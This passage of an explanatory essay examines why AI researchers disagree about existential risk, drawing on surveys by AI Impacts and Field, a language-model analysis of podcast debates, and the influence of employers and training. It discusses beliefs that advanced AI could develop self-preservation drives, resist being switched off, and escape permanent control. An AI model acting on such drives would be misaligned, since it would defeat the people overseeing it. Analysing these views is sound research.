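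The low response rate matters if worried researchers were more likely to answer. Suppose they were twice as likely to do so as the others, and let *s* be the true share who put the risk at 10% or more. Then

2*s* ÷ (2*s* + 1 − *s*) = 0.51,

which makes *s* about 34%. If worried researchers were half as likely to answer, the true share would be about 68%. Either way, a large minority at least would take the risk seriously. In 2023 the team found that most groups it could compare had responded at similar rates, but it could not compare people by opinions they had never given. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns of a bias in another direction, since such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

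People who choose to attend an event about AI risk can give very different answers. Attendees at one such event at Harvard gave an average answer of 50.5% to a question adapted from the 2023 survey, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the survey question encourages people to think of AI as an existential threat. Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate how robust the surveys' method was. The critics have a point about the numbers, because nobody can check a probability of extinction against past cases. But a leading question is less likely to explain why the median doubled between two surveys that asked the same thing.

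Another group of experts gave high probabilities partly because their definition of catastrophe included outcomes far less severe than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in three rounds. They thought 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. A financial loss of over $100 billion could count as a catastrophe.

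### What researchers want done

The AI Impacts respondents split almost evenly on the pace of AI development. Asked which pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. Only 9% wanted it much slower, up from 5% in the previous edition, so Bengio's call to stop the advance towards more capable systems would have had little support among respondents. But 72% wanted more safety research, which many people who oppose a slowdown can also support.

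Their worries are also closer to those of Gebru and her allies than to Bengio's. Asked about the next thirty years, 83% said AI making false information easier to spread was a substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46% were as worried about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. A researcher can consistently put the chance of extinction at 10% and still spend more time worrying about a harm they consider nearly certain.

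AI Impacts collected these answers well before the agent incidents of 2026. A newer Cybernews poll, from October 2026, had only 103 respondents, so it is weak evidence of how opinion has changed. Playtech, in the Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, says that nearly 40% of respondents wanted to slow the most advanced AI. Sandle (2026), apparently describing the same poll in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop such AI.

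The Cybernews respondents agreed partly with each man. About 52%, like LeCun, thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, but 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field looked for the beliefs behind such numbers. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 answered. He asked them to rate nine statements he had drawn from the most common objections and counterarguments in 42 earlier interviews.

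Field found two clusters of belief. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. These clusters are correlations across the sample, and many people held views from both.

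For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that those risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least

77 + 43 − 100 = 20%

must have agreed with both. That is a reasonable position, since a risk can be smaller than its loudest critics claim and still deserve attention. Similarly, only 27% thought existing methods could produce AGI, which favours LeCun, but 51% expected advanced AI to develop self-preservation drives, which he denies.

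Many respondents to Field's survey did not know the arguments that safety advocates consider basic. Nearly two-thirds had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) Respondents who knew less also worried less. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people), 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

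Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. His evidence is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which means that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

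The sample makes this harder to interpret. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from the fellowship that funded the study. They knew the terms and were much more worried than the other respondents, so they alone could have produced much of this weak correlation. As in the AI Impacts survey, about nine in ten of the people invited did not reply.

Field also ran a small experiment in which he gave each respondent one of four short texts, including one by Russell on alignment and a news article that did not mention AGI. None of them changed opinions enough for him to be confident of an effect. A few minutes' reading does little to familiarize someone with a subject, but if unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, Russell's clear explanation should have had some visible effect. LeCun is also a counterexample, since he had argued with Russell about instrumental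 convergence in detail and remained unconvinced.

### Where the arguments part

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied what people say when they have hours to explain themselves, using 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast from 2018 to March 2026. Two language models each summarised every guest's views on AI risk and broke them into conclusions and supporting premises, including premises the guest left unstated. A third model compared the two versions and produced a final one.

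The researchers sorted premises into five types: present or past facts, forecasts, claims about causes, value judgments and definitions. The models then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and searched for premises that could not both be true. They separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if the two speakers resolved a root disagreement.

One of their examples compares LeCun's 2024 interview with one by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%. LeCun concluded that people can manage the risks through gradual development and countermeasures, such as AI assistants that filter out manipulative messages. Yampolskiy concluded that permanently controlling superintelligence is impossible, and compared it to building a perpetual motion machine. In his view, developers would have to write the most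 complex software ever and keep it free of bugs for a century or more while the system modified itself. He added that people can recover from ordinary security failures, but not from an existential one.

Koçak and colleagues trace the dispute to three roots:

- **A forecast.** LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and Yampolskiy does not. Four other disagreements depend on this one.
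- **A causal claim.** LeCun thinks that many good AI systems could contain a bad one, so that people could recover from its failures.
- **A factual claim.** LeCun says that new technologies have always led to countermeasures. Yampolskiy's reply is that a pattern from recoverable dangers does not apply to an unrecoverable one.

LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable and largely agree about what AI could do at the time, so the researchers conclude that their values do not clash. This seems mostly right, but it misses that Yampolskiy wants a guarantee of permanent safety, while LeCun told Fridman that he did not expect a mathematical proof. A reader could accept both that people can manage the risk and that nobody can guarantee they will. The two men would still differ on how much safety to demand before building the system, which is partly a value judgment. LeCun and Bengio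 have the same disagreement when they argue about the burden of proof. Bengio, however, does not share Yampolskiy's view that control is impossible, since he is trying to design a safe system himself.

Across the debate on existential risk, the models found 7,526 pairs of contradictory conclusions. The table compares the topics the speakers discussed with the topics they disagreed about.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
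|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions made up the small remainder. Forecasts were about a tenth of the premises but a quarter of the root disagreements. People disputed facts much less than their share of the conversation would suggest. The method can detect conflicts over values. In the debate about AI companions, values made up a third of all disagreements, because speakers differed over what counts as a real relationship.

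The percentages are less reliable than they look. Fridman chose the guests, who are not a representative sample of researchers. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted chains and accepted 196 without reservation, but the figures in the table also depend on how the models later classified the disagreements. Some of those classifications are doubtful. In the LeCun example, the models labelled as factual the question of whether past countermeasures tell us anything about unrecoverable risks, though it could equally be a forecast. Reclassifying such cases as forecasts would make factual disagreements an even smaller share of the total, which would strengthen the main finding.

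The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, brought together experts who disagreed about AI risk and had them work through their differences for months. The two sides converged little, according to Koçak and colleagues. Unlike someone reading a transcript, the participants could ask one another about unstated values, but they too disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes.

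If forecasts divide researchers, events should change more minds than discussion does, and there is some evidence for this. Bengio knew Russell's arguments in 2019 but changed his mind only after using ChatGPT and seeing GPT-4. In the AI Impacts surveys, the largest shift in the expected date of human-level machines came between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, when it moved from 2059 to 2047. But LeCun saw the same systems and kept his view, because he had predicted that LLMs would not lead to human-level AI, not that they would be useless.

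### Employers, training and friends

People on each side also attribute their opponents' views to something other than evidence, most often money. Some say that AI companies' employees play down the danger to avoid regulation, and others say that they exaggerate it to make their products seem powerful. Because these explanations predict opposite opinions, someone who chooses between them after hearing what an employee says can attribute any opinion to money.

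LeCun's confidence about safety suited Meta, but he also kept saying that LLMs are a dead end, even though by 2025 this went against the company's interests. His new company would profit if he is right about LLMs, but he held that view long before founding it.

Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, depends on funders who fear AI, but he changed his mind about AI's risks two years before he launched it, and the change made him question the work he is known for. Hinton's warnings also reflected badly on his own work.

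Several current and former employees of AI companies have given warnings that the companies probably would not want to publicize. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Chivers reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) that Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, denied that such warnings were a marketing stunt and said that many executives and senior researchers sounded calmer in the press than in private. Only his colleagues can confirm what they said in private, but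 because he had resigned, he had less reason than most to promote the company.

The non-profit Palisade Research has interviewed other current and former employees of AI laboratories. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, says Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says it is at least 10%, a figure he finds absurdly high. He says he stays because he believes his work reduces the risk, and would leave otherwise. His colleague Mary Phuong tells viewers to be suspicious of her because the laboratory pays her.

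These cases refute the claim that an employer's interest determines what its researchers believe. They can't show how common such views are, because Palisade found people through its own contacts and interviewed a disproportionate number from safety teams. AI Impacts probably underrepresents researchers at frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which it draws its sample.

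Financial interest also fails to explain the views of many sceptics. Melanie Mitchell, who argued alongside LeCun at the Munk Debate, works at a non-profit research institute and does not sell AI. Financial interest is a much better explanation for Jensen Huang's certainty that there will be no doomsday, though he may sincerely believe it.

Research background explains differences between groups somewhat better. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Academics were more sceptical than frontier-company researchers that AI would start improving itself explosively. The company researchers may know more about unreleased systems, or they may have joined because they already expected fast progress. In Field's earlier survey, safety researchers rated the statement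 that catastrophic risks are overstated at 1.6 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. Many safety researchers presumably also chose their work because they were already worried.

Background explains much less about the three Turing laureates, who all spent decades on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio also changed their minds while their training stayed the same. A finer distinction, which Field borrows from the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, may help. An engineering approach starts from existing systems and their faults, while a philosophical one uses thought experiments to reason about very advanced systems. LeCun's argument about jet engines is an example of the first, and Russell's about the coffee robot is an example of the second. But the distinction describes how the two men argue more than it explains why they came to argue that way.

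The third explanation is social influence. LeCun blames effective altruism for spreading fear inside the laboratories, and the movement has helped to fund and staff AI safety research. It probably influenced who entered the field and which dangers they studied first. But social influence does not explain Bengio's views well, since he distanced himself from longtermism in the same months that he began to warn about AI. It also cannot easily explain the views of the conference authors in the AI Impacts surveys, most of whom do not work on safety. LeCun himself disagrees with Hinton and Bengio, two of his oldest friends in the field, which suggests that researchers do not simply adopt their friends' opinions.
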